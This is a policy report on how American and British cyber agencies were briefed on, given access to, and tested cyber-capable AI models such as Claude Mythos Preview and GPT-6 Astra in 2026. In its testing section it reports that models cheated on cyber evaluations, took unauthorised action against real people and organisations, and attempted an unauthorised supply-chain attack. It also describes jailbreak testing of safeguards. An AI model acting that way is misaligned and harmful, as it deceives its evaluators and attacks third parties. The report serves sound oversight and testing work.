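# Government cyber agencies and the release of AI models with hacking capabilities

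## The agencies, the models and the stages of a release

A cyber-capable model is an AI model that can find or exploit software flaws well enough to matter to attackers and defenders. During 2026 the developers of several such models, mainly the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI, told government agencies about them before the public could use them. Officials tested some of the models and helped decide who should get them first. In one case they asked for a slower launch, and in another they barred a developer from serving foreign users. Most of this was done under voluntary arrangements rather than law. The agencies have very different jobs and powers.

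### Flaws, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a weakness in a computer system or process, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of it. A patch is the software maker's fix, which every owner of the software then has to install. A flaw with no patch is a zero-day, and attackers who know of it can expect their targets to be vulnerable. Once the maker issues a patch, the flaw becomes a known or "n-day" vulnerability, and attackers can use it only against systems whose owners have not installed the patch. These definitions follow *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, an assessment that the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in May 2025.

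Once a patch is published, attackers can study it to find the flaw it fixes, then target organisations that have not installed it, according to the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's advice to businesses. In May 2025 NCSC said the gap between disclosure and exploitation was a matter of days and expected AI to shorten it. By July 2026 organisations might have only hours to install a patch, according to Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026), and Microsoft that month released fixes for a record number of vulnerabilities, more than 600.

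A model that finds flaws quickly can help both defenders and attackers. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the company discovered several new zero-days in widely used software and mobile devices while testing the OpenAI model. Irregular is disclosing them privately to the makers, who can then write patches. An attacker with the same output could have used it to break into systems that nobody yet knew how to repair.

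Attackers and defenders do not gain equally, though. An attacker needs only one working exploit, whereas a defender has to find the flaw, write the patch and get it installed everywhere. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, says the new models favour defenders who combine them with trusted access, rapid prioritisation and effective repair, and favour attackers wherever defenders still work at human speed. This is the case for giving defenders a model first, but the value of the head start depends on how much patching they do during it.

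### Why the question arose in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body founded in 2023, has tracked how fast this ability grows. It gives models tasks such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a web application, and measures each task by the time a human expert would need. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given reliability, here 80 per cent. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, gives Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of 16 minutes.

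In November 2025 the institute estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months, or growing a little under threefold a year. In February 2026 it put the doubling time at 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then performed well above both trends. The institute could not measure how far above, because Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time and there were only a few human timings for those tasks.

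A more concrete test is the cyber range, a simulated company network that the model has to break into step by step. In April 2026 UK AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a range named The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a small and weakly defended network. Two years earlier, according to the institute, the best models "could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks" (quoted in Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*).

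The newest measurement, from 1 December 2026, is in UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a range with stronger security controls and no planted route in. The two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and that its median run took about 15 hours and cost $168. The institute had spent five months building the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

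Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists three limits on what this result can support: the testers had disabled the models' safeguards (the training, filters and monitoring that should stop a released model from helping with attacks), no human defenders were watching the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than the designers intended. Peter Haigh, NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He also thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK enterprise networks on their own. One reason he gives, in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, is that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones.

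In May 2025 the NCSC judged it unlikely that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks would arrive by 2027. Zero Energy does not strictly refute that forecast, because nobody was defending the range, but it would be rash to keep planning by it. The heads of the cyber agencies of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had already warned in a joint statement of 22 June 2026 that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date within months (Five Eyes cyber security agencies, 2026).

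### The stages of a release

Developers usually release a cyber-capable model in stages, from the smallest group of users to the largest, though they may skip or reorder stages.

| Stage | Who can use the model | Whether the developer can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's own staff | Yes |
| Government access | Officials or testers at an agency | Yes |
| Trusted partners | Chosen organisations, usually to find and repair flaws in their own software | Yes, but partners keep what they have learned |
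| Restricted product | Customers, with limits that depend on the account or the request | Yes, and the developer can also tighten the limits |
| General availability | Anyone who signs up, behind safeguards | Yes for access, no for what users have already made with it |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the files | No |

The first five stages are reversible because the model normally stays on servers that the developer or a cloud company controls. Users send requests and receive answers, and the developer can close an account or withdraw the model. When unauthorised users reached Claude Mythos through a vendor's systems in April 2026, Anthropic revoked their access. A restricted product allows finer control. OpenAI set GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of cyber requests from accounts that it assesses as higher risk. These limits can fail. In OpenAI's own tests with jailbreaks, which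 are ways of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests.

Closing access to a model does not undo what users have already done with it. An exploit written with the model's help keeps working until owners of the affected systems install a patch. Competitors may also have copied part of the model's ability by distillation, which means training another model on its answers. In September 2026, the NSA, FBI and CISA accused AI companies based in China of doing this to American developers on an industrial scale.

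A government cannot recall a model once its developer has released the weights openly. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run it on their own machines and strip out its safeguards. A government assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released with open weights on 16 June 2026, could inform defenders but could not limit who used the model. Haigh, drawing on UK AISI's reporting, puts open-weight models four to six months behind the frontier and expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027. If he is right, holding back a closed model gives defenders some extra months but does not keep the capability out of circulation.

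### The agencies and their powers

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the US civilian agency that defends federal networks and helps operators of critical infrastructure such as hospitals, banks and utilities. It can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies, including deadlines for patching. In 2026 its officials were considering cutting the average deadline from three weeks to three days, according to a Reuters report cited in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”*. The directives do not apply to private AI developers, and CISA cannot require a developer to show it a model or to hold one back.

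The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, attacks foreign systems and defends the government's own national security systems. President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. Under the order, NSA's director determines which models are covered frontier models, meaning models whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. The label places no duty on a developer, because the order does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of models.

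The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) coordinates US cyber policy from inside the White House. Its head takes part in the consultations on the threshold and on the voluntary framework for developers. The office can convene agencies and companies, but it cannot regulate developers.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees to supply it. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* now uses a new name for the center. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* reports that Trump ordered agencies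 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", which is apparently the reason for the new name.

The Commerce Department also houses the export-control bureau, the Bureau of Industry and Security. Its job is to keep sensitive goods, software and technology from foreign recipients who might use them against the United States, and it can require a company to obtain a licence before supplying them. It is the only one of the seven bodies discussed here with legal power over a private developer. But that power applies to supplying foreign recipients, so it is poorly suited to limiting what anyone, at home or abroad, might do with a model.

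UK AISI studies and tests frontier models so that governments understand their risks. It often receives them before launch, as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) notes, but developers provide that access by agreement and the institute cannot stop a release. NCSC, part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, assesses cyber threats and advises organisations on how to defend themselves. It also has no legal say over when a developer releases a model.

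### Six levels of involvement

Governments have taken part in releases in six ways, which differ in how much officials can learn and how much they can change.

1. Officials are briefed when they hear the developer's account of a model. Anthropic briefed CISA about Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and the agency had no access to it.
2. They have access when they can use the model themselves. Under the order of June 2026, a developer may give the government a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.
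3. Testing means that officials run structured evaluations of what the model can do. CAISI had completed more than 40 by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, and developers frequently supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST.
4. Officials may help to choose the early users. The June order provides for developers and the government to select trusted partners together, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.
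5. They may ask for delay, which a developer is free to refuse. OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026 at the US government's request.
6. A government may be able to block or recall a model whether or not the developer agrees. The Trump administration did so in part when it banned Anthropic from offering its Mythos and Fable models to foreign users, as Cybersecurity Dive reported.

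A government need not move through these levels in order, and knowledge of a model and power over its release can belong to different agencies. UK AISI tests models in depth but cannot block any of them, while an export-control office could stop foreign sales of a model that its staff have never used.

An agency can learn about a model before the public does through a briefing or through access to the model, but access lets officials check more of what they are told. *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's state cyber centre, Cal-CSIC, shows the limits of second-hand knowledge. It attributes the main claims about the model's abilities to Anthropic and recommends patching faster, securing privileged accounts and reducing public exposure. The advice was sensible, but it would have suited almost any organisation facing almost any capable attacker.

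UK AISI had access to the model and could test it directly. Its staff found that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. A defensive agency with access could also use the model to look for flaws in the software the agency protects, if the terms of access allow it. An agency with only a briefing has to rely on the developer's account of the danger and wait for others to find the flaws.

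## Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026: CISA is briefed but has no access

Anthropic told CISA about Claude Mythos Preview before announcing the model on 7 April 2026, but the agency could not use it until about 10 June. In the meantime, NSA and dozens of private organisations were using it. Nearly everything public about the briefing comes from Anthropic, and several basic facts about it remain unknown.

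### From the leak to CISA's access

The public first heard of the model by accident. On 26 March, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that Anthropic had left a draft announcement in a publicly searchable data store, along with close to 3,000 other unpublished files. In the draft, Anthropic called Claude Mythos "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and planned to give it first to organisations that could use it to strengthen their own code. The company blamed human error, closed the store to the public and confirmed that a small group of customers was already testing the model. From that day, any official could read Anthropic's main warning in the press, so a briefing that only repeated it would be of little use.

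By 29 March Anthropic was privately warning senior officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely in 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Axios did not name the officials or their agencies. A few days later, about a week before the announcement, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held a call with the heads of Anthropic, Alphabet, OpenAI, Microsoft and two security companies. They asked about the security of AI models and how to respond to cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026), which cites CNBC. Vance grew more concerned after a White House briefing on Mythos, according to TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs*.

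On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos Preview together with Project Glasswing, a programme that gave selected organisations access to the model for defensive work. Anthropic did not plan to make the model generally available. Its post *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions over 40 further organisations that build or maintain critical software, though press reports often give "more than 40" as the total. Participants were to look for flaws in their own code and in open-source software, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for their use of the model. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups and promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

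Axios' *Scoop* reported on 21 April, citing two sources, that CISA was not among the organisations with access. It added that NSA was using the model and that CAISI, in the Commerce Department, was reportedly testing it. On 17 April, Boak and O'Brien (2026) had reported in *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* that Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, planned to meet Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and ask him about the model.

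A week after the Axios report, the federal chief information officer, Greg Barbaccia, said that no federal agency had deployed Mythos (CyberScoop, *Federal CIO cautious on Anthropic’s Mythos despite planned rollout*, 2026). This is hard to reconcile with the report about NSA, unless he meant only civilian agencies or did not count trials as deployment. The CyberScoop article also describes an email from earlier in April in which he told cabinet agencies that the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, was preparing for a controlled rollout.

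Two press reports suggest that CISA received access to Mythos around the second week of June 2026. Washington Technology's *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (2026), from about 10 June, quotes a White House official who said that CISA did not yet use Mythos but that access was "imminent". Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* cites a US official who said the following week that CISA had received full access about a week earlier, and a second person who confirmed this. Both sources in the Defense One report spoke anonymously, and CISA did not respond to a request for comment.

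CISA therefore waited about nine weeks after the announcement for access. Many Glasswing partners had already been using the model for several weeks by 7 April, so the agency was perhaps close to three months behind the first companies. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, expected other companies to release comparable models in 6 to 18 months. If it took them six months, CISA went without the model for about a third of the head start that the restricted release was meant to give defenders.

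### Who has described the briefings

In its 7 April post, Anthropic mentioned "ongoing discussions with US government officials" about the model's offensive and defensive abilities, but named no agency. An unnamed company official told Axios that Anthropic had been briefing CISA, the Commerce Department and "a broader array of actors" on the model's risks and benefits (*Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, 2026). The official would not say whether the company had briefed the Pentagon, with which it was in dispute.

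In Defense One's *Spy agencies eye new Anthropic AI model that spots cyber flaws* (2026), an Anthropic official said the company had briefed agencies including CISA and CAISI on the model's capabilities, its risks and how Anthropic was managing them. In Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, Anthropic said it gave these briefings before launching Glasswing and had offered to help the government evaluate the model. Platformer could not tell whether the government had accepted.

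Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the first confirmation from a named person in mid-April. According to Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026), Clark said the company had talked to the government about Mythos and would do the same for its next models. He spoke of the administration as a whole, so his statement does not independently confirm that CISA was briefed.

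All of these accounts come from Anthropic. CISA did not respond to Axios on the day of the announcement and twice declined to comment later in April. There is little reason to doubt that the briefing took place, since the agency could easily have denied a false claim. But Anthropic has not said whether "briefed" means a short phone call between executives or a day of technical discussion.

The general subjects of the CISA briefing are public, but neither Anthropic nor CISA has published its date or length, who attended, or whether it was classified. Nobody has said whether Anthropic identified any of the unpatched flaws or asked CISA for advice on the launch date and the choice of partners.

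It is also unclear whether officials had a chance to object. Clark said that the government "has to know about this stuff", which is a reason to inform officials but does not imply that they had a say in the decision. After the launch, the White House told Anthropic that it opposed a plan to extend access to roughly 70 more companies, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, which relays a Bloomberg report. The objection was apparently informal. Anthropic added about 150 partners on 2 June, and it is not public whether the White House had changed its mind by then.

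### What a briefing can cover

More is public about Anthropic's later briefings. On 23 April, Anthropic and OpenAI briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee in separate classified sessions. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) first reported the sessions, and A News relayed further details. On 7 and 8 May, Anthropic briefed the chief information officers of federal agencies, who run those agencies' computer systems, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month*. Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026) describes Anthropic's mid-May briefing for members of the same House committee.

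These sessions and the April accounts suggest five subjects that a developer can cover:

- Capabilities. A developer can describe its test results or show the model at work. The committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, said in the House Homeland Security Committee's *We Need to Be Able to Defend At Computer Speed* (2026) that Anthropic had given members a demonstration in which its staff told the model to find a vulnerability.
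- Unpatched flaws. In mid-April 99 per cent of the vulnerabilities that the model had found still had no patch, as Cyber Daily reported. A developer could tell officials which products contain them, so that defenders can isolate or watch those systems. The same information would help an attacker, and several of the agencies that might hear it attack foreign networks.
- The release plan. Officials can learn who will receive the model, when, and behind what safeguards. The company official's phrase about how Anthropic was managing the risks presumably refers to this.
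- Terms of access for the government itself. In late April both companies were working with federal agencies to get them access. In the mid-May session members asked whether the government was using Mythos and where CISA stood, according to a source who spoke to CyberScoop.
- Advice to defenders. The May sessions for information officers dealt mainly with protecting agencies' systems from attacks that use advanced models.

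The right mix of topics for a briefing depends on the audience. Information officers can act on advice about patching, but congressional staff don't defend the country's networks, so the April session for House staff covered critical infrastructure and a White House memo accusing China of copying American models. Congress can use a briefing to ask why the executive branch is not acting, as members did about CISA.

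For many vulnerabilities, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash of the details rather than the details themselves. A hash is a short string computed from a document, and nobody can practically reconstruct the document from it. Once a fix exists, Anthropic can release the details, and anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the company had them in April. Before the patch arrives, the hash does not help an outsider defend a system, and it would not help an agency that had learned nothing more.

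### What an agency can do with a briefing alone

An agency can warn others about a model without having access to it. On 7 April, the day of the announcement, Bessent and the Federal Reserve chair, Jerome Powell, summoned the heads of large banks to the Treasury. They wanted to make sure the banks knew of the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). A week later, the Treasury was still seeking access to the model. Cal-CSIC likewise based its 28 April bulletin to organisations in California on published claims.

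A briefed agency can also prepare its own systems. Defense One's *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (2026) cites a person who had spoken with at least three federal information officers. According to that person, the officers knew they could not wait for Mythos and were working with industry to patch faster, hear of new vulnerabilities sooner and automate more repairs. CISA could help with this under its own powers, without access to any model. On 10 June it issued a binding directive to push federal agencies to deal with the most urgent risks first.

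CISA would also typically lead efforts to work out how operators of critical infrastructure could benefit from a model like Mythos, according to Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos*. Water companies and gas suppliers often run old equipment and have few security staff, and patching a device on a ship or a cell tower takes more than a software update. An early briefing on the model should make this work easier by giving CISA time to decide which operators need help first.

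In April, though, CISA was poorly placed to use that time because its parent department, the Department of Homeland Security, was in a shutdown. Nextgov/FCW's *CISA resources ‘more limited than I would like’ amid shutdown* (2026) reports that the agency's acting director, Nick Andersen, told lawmakers on 16 April that the shutdown barred many preparatory activities and much of the usual outreach. So for part of the period just after the announcement, CISA could not fully do even the work that required only a briefing.

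Without access to Mythos, CISA could not use it to scan any systems. By June officials were discussing whether CISA should use the model to search other agencies' networks for flaws, especially in internet-facing systems. Until then federal agencies depended on Glasswing partners, which could find and repair flaws in the commercial products that agencies buy. Those repairs help an agency that uses a Microsoft operating system or a Cisco router, but they do little for software the agency wrote itself or a network its staff configured badly.

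CISA also had no way to test Anthropic's claims directly. The company said Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It published details of a small number, such as a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg. Outsiders could check these because the makers had already issued patches, but they had no way to check the rest or find out how many false alarms the model had raised.

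It would have been more useful for CISA to know how the model would perform against a real network with people defending it. Barbaccia, who had seen evaluations of Mythos, said at the end of April that they were laboratory results and that its performance in real conditions was still uncertain. UK AISI's published test could not resolve this either, because it used simulated networks. An agency that cannot run its own trials may respond too little or too much. Responding too much also does harm, because an emergency patching campaign takes staff away from flaws that attackers are already using.

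It is harder to say how much CISA lost by waiting. One of Defense One's sources cautioned that access was no "magical silver bullet", because agencies would still have to validate each reported flaw and decide how to respond. Andersen made much the same point in June. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that the bottleneck was now verifying, disclosing and patching vulnerabilities rather than finding them. In April, a longer list of flaws would have helped agencies that had their patching under control more than those with a long backlog of known flaws, which would have gained little. Earlier access would also have given CISA nine more weeks to learn which agencies were in each position.

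### Access without guidance

CISA later got the model, but a US official told Defense One in mid-June that ONCD, the White House cyber office, had not yet set parameters for the agency's use of it. It was unclear, for instance, whether CISA would go ahead with scanning other agencies' networks.

Information officers elsewhere in the government had also been complaining about the lack of guidance. Five people familiar with the matter told Defense One that ONCD had not sufficiently briefed officials on how to obtain or use Mythos. "Nobody briefed us", one of them said. The complaint was about ONCD, not Anthropic, which had held its own sessions on 7 and 8 May because no guidance was coming from the government. A developer can explain its model to an agency but cannot authorise the agency to run it on federal networks.

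Another of the five described a "general prohibition" on further dealings with Anthropic and said that agencies were "arbitrarily blocked" while private companies used the model. A different source said that the frustration varied by agency and that ONCD had in some cases lobbied for wider access. ONCD did not respond to a request for comment. All of these sources spoke anonymously, and some may have had their own quarrels with the office. But all of them, including the one who defended ONCD in other respects, agreed that guidance was missing.

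*AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* (Frazier, 2026) attributes part of the problem to ONCD's design. The office has 85 staff and few powers of its own, so its influence depends on how close its director is to the president. Citing Politico, Frazier reports that Bessent pushed for action on AI because he thought the director, Sean Cairncross, was moving too slowly on risks to infrastructure and finance. If so, the Treasury secretary was pressing harder for a response than the office responsible for coordinating it. Frazier wrote before CISA got the model, so his argument applies only indirectly to the lack of guidance.

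### Why CISA got the model late

CISA and Anthropic declined to comment when Axios reported in April that the agency lacked access to Mythos Preview. Journalists, former officials and anonymous sources have offered explanations, but none has been confirmed.

One possible explanation for the lack of access is that CISA was too weakened to pursue it. The agency had lost about a third of its staff since the start of 2025 and had not replaced its chief AI officer, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). But when Axios first reported the lack of access, it said it was unclear whether the turmoil had played any role, so the link is plausible but remains conjecture. An industry source described the agency as "at the table, not in the game", which supports the view that CISA had little influence but does not show that it asked for the model and failed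 to get it.

The government's dispute with Anthropic may also help explain why CISA had no access. After a quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon, President Trump had ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, which gave civilian officials a reason to be cautious. The order cannot be the whole explanation, because NSA is part of the Defense Department and was using Mythos anyway. Perhaps NSA, as an intelligence agency, could get an exception more easily than CISA, but that too is a guess.

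The best-supported explanation for CISA's lack of access is that the White House controlled access for civilian agencies. In April Cairncross was among the officials negotiating that access, and the budget office was preparing a controlled rollout. Together with the reported prohibition on dealing with Anthropic, this suggests that civilian agencies had to wait for a White House decision. CISA is a civilian agency, but applying this explanation to it is still an inference, since none of the sources says that the White House held back CISA in particular.

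A source familiar with Trump's thinking told Axios that the president associates CISA with its former director Chris Krebs, who vouched for the security of the 2020 election. That association may help explain the cuts to CISA and its reduced role, but no public evidence connects it to the decision about Mythos.

Anthropic's choice of partners may also have mattered. Glasswing was for organisations that build or maintain critical software, and CISA mostly advises and defends others. That could explain why CISA was not on the first list, but not why it still had no access over the next two months, when Anthropic said it was ready to work with federal officials. Knowing whether CISA asked for access in April and, if it did, who turned it down would help most in deciding between these explanations.

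## Testing before release by CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute

UK AISI could test Claude Mythos Preview before deployment, while CISA had only Anthropic's account of the model. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, get such access under voluntary agreements that leave the release decision to the developer.

### The American agreements

CAISI began as the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration created under a 2023 executive order. It made its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. By then it had arranged with UK AISI to test models jointly. The two institutes published joint pre-deployment tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and of OpenAI's o1 in December, according to the list of AISI publications.

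The Trump administration renamed the American institute CAISI in 2025 and shifted its focus from "safety" to "innovation", according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) notes that testing continued despite the change. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its two older agreements to fit the Commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

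The agreements cover testing before and after release, as well as joint research. Staff from other agencies may take part, and some of the work can happen in classified settings. So a CISA analyst could help CAISI test a model that CISA has not received. But NIST's announcement set no minimum length for a test and no penalty for a developer that ignores the findings. Later in May the Commerce Department removed the description of the three new agreements from its website without explaining why, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

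### How a test runs

Testers want a model's safeguards off when they measure how much harm it could do in the wrong hands, because a refusal does not show whether the model could have done the task. They need the safeguards on when they test whether those safeguards work, which they do by trying to break them.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the second kind of test in unusual detail. The test concerned biological misuse, but the same method can be applied to cyber misuse. From May 2025 UK AISI looked for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that defeat the safeguards across many requests. OpenAI supplied unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of the models with certain guardrails removed, its internal policies on misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor users. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts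 so that the testers could keep working. A real attacker would have none of this help and may find the same jailbreaks much harder to discover.

Cyber capability tests use several kinds of task. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model must exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. An exploit benchmark gives the model a known flaw and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. CAISI and UK AISI have used one from Carnegie Mellon University that contains 41 recent flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. In a cyber range, the model has to combine many of these skills in one long attack.

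Testing has no standard length. The work on OpenAI's safeguards ran through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 and GPT-5 in August, with meetings roughly every week. Testers limit how much computing the model may use, measured in tokens, the short pieces of text a model reads and writes. UK AISI allowed 100 million tokens for each attempt at a range, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit. An attacker who used more tokens might therefore do better than the published score suggests.

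Testers report problems to the developer, who decides what to do about them. UK AISI gave OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, to others by changing how it enforced its policies, and to others by retraining the classifiers that detect misuse. UK AISI then attacked the revised system. The institute could repeat this cycle as long as OpenAI cooperated, but it could not require a particular fix or delay the launch until one was made.

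### UK AISI's tests of Mythos Preview

UK AISI published the first results in April 2026, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 per cent of attempts at expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute then tested it on The Last Ones, a 32-step cyber range with about 20 machines. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to get from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network.

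Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It failed to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems that came first, so the test shows little about whether it can attack industrial equipment.

The newer version of Mythos that AISI described in May succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10. Ten attempts is a small sample, so even if the two versions of Mythos were equally capable, chance would produce a gap of three or more successes about one time in four. But the newer version also finished Cooling Tower, which makes a real improvement more likely. A government that tests an early version before release may therefore underestimate the one that customers eventually get.

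The range is easier than many real networks. It lacks active defenders and common security tools, and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. The attack starts after the intruder has gained a foothold, and the designers deliberately left a route to the end. For these reasons, AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network.

By July the range separated the strongest models from the rest less clearly. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that four publicly released closed models had solved it, the best of them in 6 or 7 of 10 attempts. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, solved it in one of ten attempts, shortly before the company was due to release the model's weights. Testing institutes therefore have to keep building harder ranges, as UK AISI did with Zero Energy.

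Success rates can also mislead if the model takes a shortcut the test's designers did not intend. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers therefore have to read through what the model did as well as count its successes, which takes skilled staff a long time.

Testing carries some risk that an agency avoids if it only receives a briefing. AISI disclosed that, during one routine cyber evaluation, AI agents took sustained and unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It later published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted an unauthorised supply-chain attack, an attack through software that other people rely on. AISI has since tightened the security of its testing systems and says more work remains.

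### CAISI's staff and money

CAISI's count of more than 40 completed evaluations by May 2026 is hard to interpret because NIST did not break it down by subject, depth or whether the model was already on sale. A quick run through a standard benchmark and a long attack on a model's safeguards could each count as one evaluation.

Gold's *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* quotes Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who said that CAISI had far less staff and computing power for rigorous testing than the big technology companies. She thought the new agreements could bring in more resources. For cyber tests, the shortage of staff may matter more than the shortage of computing power. UK AISI can run a model on its Zero Energy range cheaply, but building the range took five months.

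CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. Transformer puts the 2026 figure at about $15 million by adding half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. By its count, UK AISI has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. Both comparisons imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million. A bill before the House of Representatives would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million, still far below UK AISI's.

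Transformer describes CAISI as having some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who formerly led work on model alignment at OpenAI. But it also found that in the safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, the developers credited UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with finding none. This comparison may understate CAISI's work, because developers choose what to put in these documents and would have to leave out anything classified.

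The centre has also lacked steady leadership. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days, reportedly because he had worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The head of NIST was still acting director in November, according to AP.

### The reported order to stop publishing

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented the executive order of 2 June. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the report and names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials. CAISI could reportedly still test models and share its findings within the government.

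The timing makes the report somewhat plausible. The June order directed the Treasury, NSA and CISA to develop a classified benchmark for cyber capability, and some officials thought this gave a new group work that CAISI already did. But the White House neither confirmed nor denied the instruction. Its spokeswoman, Liz Huston, said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

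Two members of Congress then wrote to the administration. In a letter of 30 June, Republican Senator Ted Budd asked officials to let CAISI publish as far as possible (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked the Commerce secretary in August to justify the block. The letters show concern in both parties, but both relied on press reports, so they add no evidence that the instruction exists.

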